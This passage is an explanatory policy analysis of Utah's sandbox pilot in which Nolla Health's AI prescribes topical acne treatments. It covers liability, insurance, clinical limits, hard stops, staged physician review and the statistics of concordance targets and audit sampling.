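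Section 4(D) of Nolla's contract preserves the remedies of a user or third party who is "physically harmed". A burn from a cream would clearly qualify, but a data leak or a misleading charge would not. The word "physically" seems deliberate, since another clause refers to "physical, medical, or legal harm". A company could argue that by preserving claims for physical harm, the contract implicitly waives other claims.

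That argument is weak. Section 4(D) lists claims that the agreement does not prevent, but it does not bar claims it leaves out. Section 4(C) keeps Nolla subject to all laws that the agreement does not change, including privacy, consumer protection and negligence law. Patients also did not sign the agreement, and two state agencies and a company usually cannot waive someone else's right to sue.

The exceptions in Section 4(D) are more likely to affect a real case. The section preserves claims "except as related to the relief granted" and only under laws that the agreement has not waived or modified. Nolla could use these exceptions against a patient who argued that treatment by an unlicensed AI was negligent in itself, but it would have much more difficulty using them against one who argued that the AI chose the wrong drug. The Office's assurance is therefore probably right about ordinary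 malpractice claims but too broad about claims that depend on a waived rule.

Unlike Doctronic's contract, Nolla's agreement with Utah bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim, limit, restrict or exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's authorised outputs. Nolla also had to submit its user terms to the Office before the pilot began. Many software companies cap their liability to a customer at the price of the service, which would make a claim for medical harm almost worthless to a Nolla patient on the $4.99 plan.

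The ban has gaps. It does not mention arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator but do not necessarily reduce what the company owes. It is also one of the obligations that the Office can relax in writing. A patient might have trouble enforcing it directly, because the promise is to the state. The Office's review of the terms is therefore more useful than a right to complain about them later, if the Office reads them closely.

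### Insurance and the state's own immunity

The Office requires participants to arrange how they would pay malpractice claims before they enrol a patient, because a right to sue is of little use if the company cannot pay. They must either carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers clinical risks from AI or self-insure, which means paying claims out of their own funds.

An insurer can pay injured patients even if the company fails, but a self-insured company can pay only while it has money. Nolla had reported raising $4.5 million in an early funding round, which might cover several claims for skin reactions but not a long series of serious ones. In its public answers, the Office does not give a minimum amount of cover or say whether Nolla chose insurance or self-insurance.

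It is also unclear where the insurance requirement appears in the contracts. The Office says its agreements contain it, but the Doctronic contract signed in October 2025 has no insurance clause and requires only that the company have the financial resources to use its AI responsibly. The Office may have added the requirement in a later amendment or imposed it during vetting. A written clause would be better for patients, because the company would then clearly breach the contract if it let the insurance lapse.

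Patients probably cannot recover damages from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's guide to the sandbox cites the Act for the principle that the state is "not responsible for what a participant does". Utah's general law on governmental immunity also protects the state from most claims over decisions to grant licences and similar authorisations. Doctronic's contract requires the company to hold the Office and the Division harmless from claims arising from its work under the agreement, so Doctronic would have to bear the cost if a patient sued them.

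The state therefore decides whether the safeguards are good enough but does not pay for harm to patients if they are not. This is normal for a regulator, since a medical licensing authority does not compensate patients harmed by a careless physician either. But it makes Nolla's ability to pay more important.

### Harm from a prescription within the protocol

Suppose the AI prescribes tretinoin, a cream on its approved list, to an eligible patient who then develops a severe skin reaction. The Division could not treat the prescription as unlicensed practice if Nolla had followed the agreement. The patient could still sue Nolla, and perhaps the named physician, for negligence.

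The patient would have to prove that the care fell below an acceptable standard and caused the injury. Tretinoin often irritates skin even when a dermatologist prescribes it, so irritation alone would not prove substandard care. Nolla would point out that it had followed a protocol reviewed by clinicians, which would help its defence but should not decide the case, because the agreement is expressly not a state endorsement. The patient could argue that the protocol itself was poor, for example because it omitted a question about an obvious risk.

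Courts have little experience deciding what counts as careful conduct by an AI. They could compare the AI's conduct with a competent physician's, or ask whether the company designed and monitored the software properly. The first test would be easier for patients to use, since a dermatologist could testify about the treatment without knowing how the software works.

Evidence may be hard to get under either test. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites concerns that some AI vendors write broad protections for themselves into contracts while patients struggle to obtain records. Doctronic's exemption from the record-keeping duty in the telehealth law makes that concern more serious, although the company promised to log every decision its AI makes. Federal privacy rules generally give patients a right to copies of their medical records,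 but a record of a visit may not explain why an AI chose a drug.

### A prescription outside the protocol

The clinical limits in Schedule B allow only certain topical drugs. If the AI ordered an oral antibiotic, the relief would not cover the prescription. The Division could then treat it as unlicensed practice, and the Office could remove Nolla from the programme.

The effect on Nolla's protection for its other prescriptions is less certain. Doctronic's relief applies "so long as" the company abides by its agreement, which could mean that one breach suspends all of the relief. But under another clause in that agreement, the Office can respond to a failure by asking for more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void only if the company cannot offer an adequate plan. Under this second clause, an isolated error that the company corrected would probably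 not expose every earlier renewal to enforcement.

The patient would have a stronger claim than in the first case, because Nolla had promised the state that its AI would not order such a drug, and breaking that promise would be good evidence of carelessness. The exceptions in Section 4(D) would not help Nolla, since the agreement granted no relief for an oral antibiotic. The named physician might also lose protection. Doctronic's schedule protects a named prescriber only for renewals under the agreement, and a similar clause for Nolla would presumably cover only the approved acne treatments.

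### A data leak

The agreement does not excuse a leak of face scans and medical answers, which could embarrass patients without injuring them physically. The Office says taking part in a pilot "loosens no privacy obligation", and Nolla's contract forbids the company to sell, lease or license user data and allows disclosure only in listed situations, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy. Nolla must also take reasonable precautions against leaks, including keeping separate systems for testing and live use.

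Doctronic's contract expressly states that it does not waive any privacy or cybersecurity law. The data and cybersecurity sections of Nolla's agreement omit that statement, but the general rule in Section 4(C) has the same effect.

After a leak, patients would still be in a weaker position than after a physical injury. Section 4(D) does not expressly preserve their claims, and the ban on disclaimers probably doesn't apply, because a leak is not an output of the AI, so Nolla's user terms might limit what it owes. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, does not let patients sue for a breach, so federal regulators would have to enforce it. Patients would have to sue Nolla under state law, perhaps for negligence or for breaking its own privacy promises, and show that the leak caused them a loss.

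### A named physician who never saw the patient

In Nolla's final stage, physicians need to review as few as one in ten prescriptions. The rest could carry the name of a physician who had neither met the patient nor read the file. If one of those patients were harmed, the Office has publicly pointed to "an accountable practitioner behind every order", but what that accountability means depends on who is asking.

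If Nolla's Schedule A follows Doctronic's, the Division probably could not discipline the physician. Doctronic's schedule protects clinicians who do not interact with the patient, which gives them an odd incentive to avoid contact. A physician who messaged a patient to check on a rash would lose that protection and have to meet the ordinary professional standards. The rule makes sense if the named physician is only a formality, but it undermines the idea that this person oversees the patient's care.

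The patient could still try to sue the physician. A malpractice claim normally requires a relationship between physician and patient, and the physician would argue that none existed. The patient would reply that the physician let the company use the physician's licence and NPI to obtain the drug, and should accept the responsibility that goes with them. A court could also consider whether the physician took reasonable care in approving the protocol, without pretending that the physician had made a decision about the individual patient.

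Nolla is the more obvious defendant because it designed and runs the system, and it may also be liable for the negligence of physicians it employs. If a court found that the physician owed the patient no duty, the patient could realistically collect compensation only from Nolla's insurance or its own funds.

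## Which patients the AI may treat and which drugs it may prescribe

Nolla's legal protection covers only the services described in Schedule B, which sets the pilot's clinical limits. The AI may treat adults in Utah who have mild to moderate acne, and it may prescribe only topical drugs. Nolla chose acne because it is "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence", according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

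Within these limits, the AI makes some decisions and fixed rules determine the others. A hard stop is a fixed rule that blocks a prescription or sends the case to a human clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls such rules "deterministic", meaning the same information always produces the same result. The information may still be wrong, because it comes from the patient's answers or the AI's reading of a photograph.

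### From the questionnaire to the renewal

The questionnaire covers the patient's general health and family history, and the app then scans the face. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the AI then identifies the acne, rates how oily the skin is and produces a numerical severity score. It combines the score with the patient's answers to recommend one or more drugs from a list of eight approved treatments.

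The state's description and the press reports together suggest this division of work:

| Step | What the AI decides | What fixed rules decide |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Little or nothing | Whether an answer excludes the patient, for example because of age or pregnancy |
| Face scan | Whether the marks are acne, and what kind | Nothing about the diagnosis itself |
| Grading | The severity score | Whether the score is too high for the AI to treat |
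| Prescription | Which treatment suits the patient | Which drugs are available to choose from |
| Follow-up | Probably whether the skin is improving | When a problem must go to a clinician |
| Renewal | Probably whether the same treatment still suits | Whether the patient is still eligible |

The AI must also hand over a case if it cannot "confidently select a treatment". The phrase comes from a news summary that Responsibility2nd (2026) reposted on an internet forum in *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors*, so it is weaker evidence than the state's own account. The rule would not catch cases in which the AI is confident but wrong.

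KSL reported that Nolla can send the medicine to the patient's home or the prescription to a local pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a direct line in every agreement that involves prescriptions, so a pharmacist who doubts an order can call a licensed professional at the company.

In the first weeks of treatment, the weekly check-ins can reveal irritation or an allergic reaction, but they can't yet show much about whether the drug works. Most patients on tretinoin start to improve within 6 to 12 weeks, according to *Can an AI Doctor Prescribe Acne Medication?*, a page on the website of Doctronic, a competitor. That figure matches ordinary medical advice. If the system treated slow progress in week three as failure, it would send many patients to clinicians unnecessarily, but if it waited too long, patients whose acne was getting worse could develop scars.

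Acne often returns when treatment stops, so many patients will need renewals. A renewal is easier than the first prescription because the system has a record of how the patient responded. However, the eligibility questions protect a patient at renewal only if the app asks them again, because someone who was not pregnant when she answered in October may be pregnant in January.

### The drugs on the list, and those left off it

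The state names three of the permitted drugs. Tretinoin, a relative of vitamin A, helps keep pores from clogging. Clindamycin is an antibiotic that reduces bacteria and inflammation. Azelaic acid has a milder effect on clogged pores and bacteria, and can fade the dark marks that acne leaves.

TechSpot reported that Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, described the side effects of the eight treatments as limited to local irritation or dryness. That is true of the common side effects, but the official labelling for topical clindamycin also warns of rare, severe bowel inflammation, and azelaic acid can lighten darker skin. Patients need to be told about these effects too, particularly if they have a history of bowel disease.

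The AI may not order any oral drug that acts throughout the body, any oral hormonal therapy or isotretinoin (formerly sold as Accutane). These exclusions fit well with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's general principle that it is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm and the harm would be harder to undo.

- **Isotretinoin** can cause miscarriage and severe birth defects. Prescribers in the United States must join a federal safety programme, which requires pregnancy tests for patients who could become pregnant.
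- **Oral antibiotics**, such as doxycycline, expose the whole body to the drug. They can upset the stomach and encourage resistant bacteria, and doxycycline can discolour a baby's developing teeth if a patient takes it later in pregnancy.
- **Hormonal therapies** include some contraceptive pills, which slightly raise the risk of blood clots, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium in the blood and may harm a male fetus.

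A patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it and recover within days. For these oral drugs, a prescriber may need a blood test, a blood pressure reading or a pregnancy test, none of which a face scan can replace.

The state's ban on controlled substances, such as opioids, makes little practical difference to Nolla, since none of the standard acne drugs is one.

Patients can still get oral drugs through Nolla from human clinicians, who prescribe them under the ordinary licensing rules. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical advisor, told KSL that his team handles medicines that aren't topical. Nolla is also exploring birth control, and Fadul sees potential in conditions such as urinary tract infections and influenza. The current agreement does not allow the AI to prescribe for any of these.

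### The severity limit and the other hard stops

The Investigator Global Assessment (IGA) is a scale on which a clinician rates acne by its overall appearance. Several versions exist. The one that the FDA recommends for drug trials has five grades:

- **0, clear:** no acne.
- **1, almost clear:** a few blackheads or whiteheads and at most one small inflamed spot.
- **2, mild:** some blackheads or whiteheads and no more than a few inflamed spots, but no nodules (large, deep lumps).
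- **3, moderate:** many blackheads or whiteheads, some inflamed spots and at most one small nodule.
- **4, severe:** many spots of both kinds and possibly a few nodules.

Nolla's system must block or escalate a patient who scores above 3.5. Clinicians normally give whole grades, so for them the limit separates moderate from severe. The decimal suggests that Nolla's AI produces finer scores. If so, a small error near the limit could determine whether a patient can receive a cream from the AI, since a score of 3.4 would allow it and 3.6 would not.

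The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists the hard stops but mostly leaves out the medical reasons, which vary in strength.

| Hard stop | Main reason | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | Extra caution, and the need for a parent's consent | Identity check |
| Severe acne or nodules and cysts | Risk of scarring, and a likely need for oral drugs | The AI's reading of the scan |
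| Pregnancy or breastfeeding | Possible harm to the baby, and limited evidence on some drugs | The patient's answer |
| Known contraindication, such as an allergy | A listed drug may be dangerous for this patient | The patient's answer |
| Organ impairment | A more complicated case, often with other medicines | The patient's answer |

Of the exclusions, the one for severe acne has the strongest justification, because creams alone often fail and scars can be permanent. According to *Acne Telemedicine Visit*, a page from the telehealth company AZOVA, dermatologists can assess the risk of scarring and may combine several treatments for severe acne or consider isotretinoin.

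The organ impairment rule is stricter than these drugs alone would require, since little of a topical drug reaches the liver or kidneys. But someone with a transplanted kidney may take medicines that cause spots resembling acne, and a clinician should check for this before anyone prescribes a cream.

The pregnancy rule is also broader than strictly necessary. Doctors commonly consider azelaic acid acceptable during pregnancy but usually advise against tretinoin. Nolla could have let its AI make that distinction, but sending every pregnant patient to a clinician is simpler to check and avoids relying on the AI to choose correctly.

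### Reaching a physician

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, patients in any active pilot may request a free telehealth consultation with a licensed physician at any hour, without giving a reason. This protects patients whose problem does not match a hard stop, such as someone who thinks the AI's assessment of their skin is wrong.

The company describes this service slightly differently from the state. Its announcement promised free messaging with a physician, according to ABC News, but messaging is not a consultation. Fadul told KSL that licensed "medical providers", a term that could include nurse practitioners, were available through telehealth around the clock. The state's version offers patients the most, although a right to request a consultation at any hour doesn't guarantee an immediate one.

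In all the prescribing pilots, the AI must also stop if the patient's condition seems to be getting worse, if identity details or records do not match, or if any safety concern arises. The Office says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. This is hard to achieve fully, because a clinician's time costs money and a patient's $4.99 a month covers little of it. Nolla therefore has a commercial reason to keep escalations low, whatever the terms of its contract.

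### Why a first prescription is harder

Nolla's AI must diagnose the patient itself, whereas an AI that renews prescriptions can rely on a clinician's diagnosis. If Nolla's AI gets the diagnosis wrong, the severity grade and the choice of drug are almost irrelevant.

Several conditions look like acne in a photograph. Rosacea causes redness and bumps on the face, and tretinoin can irritate it. Infected hair follicles may need a different treatment. Sudden acne in a woman with irregular periods can be a sign of a hormonal disorder, which a cream would not treat. A skin cancer can occasionally resemble a pimple that does not heal.

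The AI has only a scan of the face and a questionnaire, while a dermatologist in a clinic can feel whether a lump is deep, look at the chest and back, and ask unplanned questions. Redness is also harder to see on dark skin, so an AI trained mostly on photographs of light skin could underrate the severity of acne in patients with darker skin.

After the first stage of Nolla's agreement, a patient may start treatment before a physician has seen the diagnosis. The Office tells the public that where an agreement allows AI to support diagnosis, a licensed clinician reviews the work "before it changes anyone's care", but for Nolla this is true only in the first stage.

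### Five applicants

The pilot is meant for patients such as a 24-year-old with mild acne who has some blackheads and a few inflamed spots, takes no other medicines and is not pregnant. No hard stop applies to her. The AI might grade her acne at 2 and choose tretinoin or azelaic acid. If the tretinoin dried her skin, she could report it at the next check-in or ask for a physician. A wrong choice between the two creams would probably cause some discomfort and a few weeks' delay.

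A 17-year-old cannot use the service, even with the same acne as an eligible patient. Doctors routinely prescribe tretinoin to teenagers, and Intermountain's *Better access to treatment for acne* advertises a service for patients aged 12 to 64 in Utah and five other states. Those patients fill out a questionnaire and consult a pharmacist by phone, for $39 plus the cost of medication. The age limit is therefore a precaution about the AI more than the drugs, and it excludes many of the people most likely to have acne. Fadul told KSL that he hoped to lower it to 13 if the data supported this.

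**An adult with nodules** should reach a clinician, but this depends on the AI recognising the nodules, which lie deep in the skin and can be easier to feel than to see. If the AI mistook several for ordinary inflamed spots, it might give a score of 3, and the severity rule would not block the patient. The case of a single small nodule is less clear because it is compatible with moderate acne on the FDA's version of the scale, yet the state's summary lists "nodulocystic" cases among those the system must block or escalate, so a cautious system would escalate this patient too.

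A patient may hide a pregnancy or not know about it. In either case she would answer "no", the hard stop would not apply, and the AI could prescribe tretinoin. Physicians who reviewed the case in the first stage would probably not notice the error, because they would be reading the same answer.

The formulary gives some protection to a pregnant patient who wrongly says she is not pregnant and so does not trigger the hard stop. The skin absorbs little topical tretinoin. Studies of pregnant women who used it have not shown a clear increase in birth defects, though they are too small to rule one out. The same false answer would be far more dangerous with isotretinoin, which the AI cannot prescribe. Human dermatologists also usually take a patient's word about pregnancy before prescribing a cream. Nolla could reduce the risk by asking about the patient's last period, repeating the question at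 each check-in and explaining why the answer matters.

**A patient whose topical treatment has failed** probably needs something the AI cannot prescribe. If it fails during the pilot, Fadul says the patient moves to one of Nolla's clinicians, who could consider an oral antibiotic. It is less certain what happens to someone whose creams failed before they joined. The state's examples of hard stops don't include earlier failure, so the AI might offer another cream from the list. That would be reasonable for someone who had used tretinoin for only three weeks, but it would waste time for someone who had used several creams correctly for months.

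### What is known about the AI's accuracy

Nolla claims that clinicians agree with its recommendations in more than 96 percent of cases, according to the news summary that Responsibility2nd reposted. The summary does not give the number of cases or explain whether "agree" means that clinicians would have chosen the same drug or only that they found the AI's choice acceptable. The second standard is much easier to meet. Clinicians are also more likely to accept the AI's answer if they see it before forming their own view.

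Fadul's figure of more than 10,000 cases tested before launch has a similar problem. If the 96 percent came from those cases, which neither report states, clinicians would have disagreed with the AI in up to 400 of them. It would matter a great deal whether they disagreed about which of two similar creams to prescribe or about patients the AI should not have treated at all.

An overall agreement rate can be high even when the AI misses many of the patients who need a doctor. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 950 are suitable for the AI and 50 need a doctor. The AI treats all 950 correctly but recognises only 30 of the other 50. It agrees with clinicians in 980 cases, or 98 percent, but misses 40 percent of the people who needed a doctor. The useful figure for safety is the share of unsuitable patients the AI catches, which Nolla does not appear to have published.

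Nolla Health has experience, having reported treating 50,000 patients abroad, but that number doesn't measure how accurate its AI was. Results for other acne-grading systems don't establish this either, because accuracy depends on the camera, the lighting, the patients' skin tones and how each system defines its grades.

A stronger test would compare the AI's diagnosis and grade with those of dermatologists who examined the same patients in person without seeing the AI's answer. Agreement based on photographs alone is weaker evidence because the AI and the reviewers can miss the same deep nodule. Another test would measure whether patients' skin improves. Researchers have run an eight-week randomised trial of machine-learning skincare recommendations for mild to moderate acne, in which the evaluators did not know which treatment each patient had received. A similar trial of Nolla's service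 could show whether its patients do as well as patients treated by a clinician from the start.

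## What must be shown before physicians review fewer prescriptions

Before its AI may send a prescription that no physician has seen, Nolla must show that reviewing physicians agree with the AI in at least 95 percent of cases and that the AI has not missed a hard stop. The company also needs written approval from the state. Nolla tested 10,000 cases before launch, but it must still meet these requirements because every pilot in the programme begins under direct physician review.

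### The three stages

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the type of review at each stage. The patient numbers and minimum lengths come from Nolla's announcement, as quoted by ABC News.

| Stage | Size and minimum length | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 patients, at least 4 weeks | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
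| 2 | Up to 500 patients, at least 8 weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | No size or length given | Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

The largest change for patients comes between the first and second stages. A physician who disagrees with the AI can stop the prescription in the first stage, but in the second the patient may have used the cream for several days before the physician reads the file. A week's delay does little harm if the AI chose the weaker of two suitable creams. It matters more if the patient is allergic to the drug, and the patient would probably notice a reaction before the physician did.

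The Office says a company must show "sustained" concordance of at least 95 percent and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases" to move to the second stage. Nolla's announcement gives the same 95 percent figure, but its other target is "zero serious adverse events" instead of no missed hard stops. It applies both targets to each move between stages, whereas the Office gives figures only for the move to the second.

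The AI misses a hard stop when it prescribes for someone whom a fixed rule should have blocked, even if the patient comes to no harm, whereas a serious adverse event involves serious harm to a patient. Acne creams seldom cause such harm, and in the first stage two physicians should catch the AI's mistakes before any patient receives the drug, so even a poor system would probably get through 100 patients without a serious adverse event. The rule on hard stops is the more demanding test. Nolla may have to meet both, since its announcement introduces its list of targets with the word "including".

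Meeting the targets only allows the company to apply. The Office says pilots move out of full supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a company that misses a benchmark does not advance.

### Where the published accounts differ

ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each prescription in the first stage and physicians checking a weekly sample in the third. The Office and Nolla both say two physicians and a monthly sample, and they are more likely to be right because they are the parties to the contract. For the second stage, ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews, which may also be accurate because "at least weekly" is a minimum that Nolla could exceed.

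The accounts are also somewhat unclear about whether the 500 patients include the first 100. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage would cover roughly the next 500 patients after the first 100, for a total of about 600. But "up to 500 patients" could instead be a running total, which would leave 400 for the second stage. The difference has little effect on the statistics.

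The Office wants evidence from "hundreds of cases", but Nolla's first stage has only 100 patients. Each patient probably receives one prescription in the first month, so this stage would not produce hundreds of cases. The Office may be counting applicants whom the AI turned away or cases from before the launch, or it may be describing care pathway pilots in general, without Nolla's numbers in mind. If it means hundreds of new prescriptions in Utah, Nolla would have to stay in the first stage well beyond its hundredth patient.

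Schedule B governs all of these points. Neither the Office's website nor a press release can change it.

The word "independent" is also ambiguous. The Office requires "two independent Utah-licensed physicians", which could mean physicians with no ties to Nolla. Nolla's announcement says two physicians "independently review" each prescription, which means only that they work separately, so both could be on Nolla's payroll. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Fadul belongs to the physician team overseeing the pilot. This makes Nolla's reading more plausible, although it provides a weaker safeguard.

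### What returns the pilot to full review

If a care pathway pilot has a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, the company must report it to the state within 24 hours. The AI must immediately stop issuing prescriptions on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing every case, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its public answers.

More physician review is an odd response to a data breach, since checking prescriptions doesn't fix a leak. But the rule gives Nolla a strong reason to protect its data, because a breach would interrupt its cheapest way of operating.

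The list does not include a fall in concordance. Suppose physicians agreed with 97 percent of the AI's choices in the first stage but only 90 percent in the second. Nolla could not advance to the third stage, but the Office's public answers do not provide for an automatic return to the first. They also do not provide for one if the AI misses a hard stop in the second stage without serious harm to the patient. Schedule B may cover these cases, because the Office asks all healthcare applicants to explain how they would return to an earlier phase if results worsened. The Office could also end the agreement, but it might hesitate to do so over a modest decline.

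It is also unclear what "severe" means and whether the AI must have caused the event. Going to hospital with severe bowel inflammation after using topical clindamycin would almost certainly count, even if the AI had followed every rule, but a broken leg should not. Companies running drug trials usually report serious events first and decide on the cause later. That approach would be sensible here, although it would lead to some unnecessary pauses.

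Full review would be expensive for Nolla once it had many patients. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month in the third stage, physicians would normally audit about 100 of them. If full review resumed, they would have to review all 1,000, and would carry out 2,000 reviews if two physicians again had to review each prescription. Nolla would need to have those physicians available at short notice or make patients wait. The Office does not say publicly what the company must show before the AI can resume issuing prescriptions by itself.

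### What 100 cases can show

Physicians' agreement with the AI in 95 of 100 cases is consistent with a long-run agreement rate anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At 89 percent, physicians would object to about one prescription in nine.

How well the target separates good systems from poor ones depends on the number of cases. The table shows the chance that an AI would reach 95 percent agreement, assuming the cases are independent.

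| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing with 100 cases | Chance of passing with 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 93% | 29% | 4% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% |
| 98% | 98% | Almost 100% |

With 100 cases, most systems whose true rate is 90 percent would miss the target, but more than a quarter of those at 93 percent would meet it. The target could also delay a system whose true rate is high enough. If the true rate in Utah were 96 percent, close to the figure Nolla already claims, the company would have about a one in five chance of missing the target on its first 100 patients.

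If a company at 93 percent could try again with another 100 patients, its chance of passing at least once would rise from 29 to about 50 percent. Its chance would be even higher if it could apply on any day when its running average was above 95 percent. The Office can prevent this by fixing the number of cases in advance or by counting all attempts together, and its use of the word "sustained" suggests that a brief period above 95 percent would not be enough.

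A perfect record on hard stops also doesn't rule out later misses. If the AI misses a hard stop in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, which is about 3 percent for 100 cases and about 0.6 percent for 500. If Nolla later treated 10,000 patients, a rate of 0.6 percent would mean 60 prescriptions for people the AI should have turned away.

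These figures overstate the evidence because they count every patient as a test of the hard stops. An 18-year-old with mild acne and no other conditions has no hard stop for the AI to miss. If only 10 of the first 100 applicants were pregnant, had severe acne or met another exclusion, catching all 10 would rule out only miss rates above about 26 percent. If there were 50 such applicants, catching all of them would rule out miss rates above about 6 percent.

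The Office could get a better answer without waiting for more patients by asking Nolla to run several hundred test cases that should each trigger a hard stop, including contradictory answers and photographs of deep nodules. Such tests suit fixed rules, which either work or don't. They are less reliable for checking how well the AI assesses faces, because the test photographs may be clearer than the ones patients take at home.

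### What a 10 percent sample would catch

In the third stage, physicians don't read the files for most prescriptions, either before or after they are issued. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 5 are wrong. If physicians check a random 10 percent, each wrong prescription has a 90 percent chance of not being reviewed. The chance that all 5 go unreviewed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so physicians would find at least one only 41 percent of the time.

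After six months of reviewing at the same rate, physicians would have about a 96 percent chance of having found at least one wrong prescription. By then the AI would have issued about 30 wrong prescriptions, and physicians would have reviewed about 3 of them. To be 95 percent sure of catching at least one in any given month, physicians would need to review about 45 percent of all prescriptions.

A monthly sample of 100 prescriptions can reveal common faults but is unlikely to reveal rare ones. If the AI started to choose badly for 5 percent of patients after a software update, about 5 prescriptions in the next sample would be wrong, and physicians would probably notice. If one patient in a thousand had a skin cancer that was mistaken for acne, physicians would be unlikely to find such a case in the sample.

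The Office also requires physicians to review every reported adverse event. This should catch many cases of irritation or allergy, since patients notice them and Nolla asks about progress each week. But a misdiagnosed patient may have nothing to report except slow improvement, which is normal in the first weeks of acne treatment.

Physicians can fairly estimate the AI's error rate if they review a random sample of prescriptions. They would find more mistakes by concentrating on doubtful cases, such as severity scores just below the limit of 3.5, but they could not use that sample to estimate the overall error rate. Nolla could do both by drawing the required 10 percent at random and having physicians review the doubtful cases as well.

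### What concordance leaves out

Physicians can agree with the AI and still be wrong. In Nolla's first stage, physicians appear to judge the same photographs and questionnaire as the AI, so both can miss the same deep nodule, and Nolla would record this as agreement. A second physician who looked at the same image would probably miss the nodule too.

Agreement on treatment can also hide disagreement about the diagnosis. In its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic cited a study of its own AI in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of visits, while the treatment plans matched in 99.2 percent. So in at least 91 visits, the AI and the clinician chose the same treatment despite different leading diagnoses. The same could easily happen with Nolla, because doctors use azelaic acid for both acne and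 rosacea. A physician who thought the patient had rosacea might approve the cream even though the AI had diagnosed acne. That patient would get a suitable drug, but the next patient with rosacea might get tretinoin, which can make the condition worse.

A disagreement isn't always the AI's error. In the same study, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better in 36.1 percent of the visits in which the diagnoses differed. Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors, so the company had an interest in the result, but the general point is sound. Nolla could fail its target because its reviewers were sometimes wrong.

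**Reviewers may accept the AI's suggestions too readily.** Researchers call this tendency "automation bias". In experiments with images of skin cancer, wrong advice from an AI misled even expert clinicians. A physician who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may also read the next one less carefully.

Nolla could largely avoid this problem in the first stage by having each physician review the patient's photographs and answers and record a diagnosis, a severity grade and a choice of drug before seeing the AI's choice. The extra time would be small for 100 patients. In its public answers, the Office requires two physicians but does not say whether they must decide before they see the AI's recommendation. If both see it beforehand, the second physician adds much less protection than one who decides independently.

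**Physicians also disagree with each other.** Several creams may suit the same patient, so two dermatologists can reasonably choose different ones. The State of Utah reported in slides on Doctronic's early results that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. That is encouraging for Doctronic, but a fixed target such as 95 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree among themselves. If two dermatologists would choose the same acne drug only 85 percent of the time, an AI as good as either of them would miss a 95 percent target based on identical choices.

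The result therefore depends on whether Nolla counts only identical choices as agreement, or any choice the physician finds acceptable. The looser standard is probably a better measure of safety, since a patient is not harmed by getting the second-best of two suitable creams. However, reviewers who tend to defer to the AI will find more of its choices acceptable.

How agreement is counted can determine whether an AI meets its target. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI in 91 percent of cases at first and in 97 percent after a secondary review. The AI would have met Nolla's target of 95 percent only after the secondary review. Such a review can correct physicians' mistakes, but it inflates the agreement rate if it covers only the cases in which they disagreed with the AI, because the cases in which they wrongly agreed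 are never re-examined.

Nolla also needs a rule for cases where only one of the two physicians agrees with the AI. If each physician agrees with the AI 97 percent of the time and their disagreements are unrelated, both would agree with it in only about 94 percent of cases. Nolla would then pass if it averaged the two physicians' rates, but fail if it counted only cases where both agreed with the AI.

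Because two physicians judge every case, the first stage will also directly measure how often they agree with each other. The state could compare that figure with how often each of them agrees with the AI. If the physicians agreed with each other in 92 percent of cases and with the AI in 91 percent, the AI would be about as consistent as a third physician. If they agreed with each other in 99 percent and with the AI in 95 percent, Nolla would still meet its target, but the AI would be making choices that physicians rarely make.

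An AI can also raise its concordance by escalating difficult cases to a physician. TechTarget reported that Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. This caution is good for patients, and the state welcomed it in its slides. But 95 percent agreement on the easiest half of cases is less impressive than 95 percent on nearly all of them, so one has to read the agreement rate alongside the escalation rate. If Nolla later adjusted its AI to escalate fewer patients, the concordance measured earlier would no longer apply.

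Yusuf Yeşil, a physician and health AI researcher, raises the more basic objection that agreement in a retrospective review shows that a system followed its protocol, but not that patients avoid harm over time. He calls for rigorous prospective trials before a state removes human oversight entirely. He was writing mainly about refills, where a missed change in the patient's health may cause harm months later. A wrong acne cream carries less risk, and any harm usually appears sooner.

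### How Legion's and Doctronic's thresholds compare

Utah has set different thresholds for the companies whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce has published the thresholds for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, and Doctronic's are in its signed contract.

| | Nolla | Legion Health | Doctronic, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approval before sending | First 100 patients | First 250 requests | First 250 patients |
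| Agreement needed | At least 95% | Above 98% | No figure |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 1,000 patients |
| Agreement needed | At least 95%, according to Nolla | Above 99% | No figure |
| Final stage | At least 10% a month | Monthly random sample | 5–10% a month |

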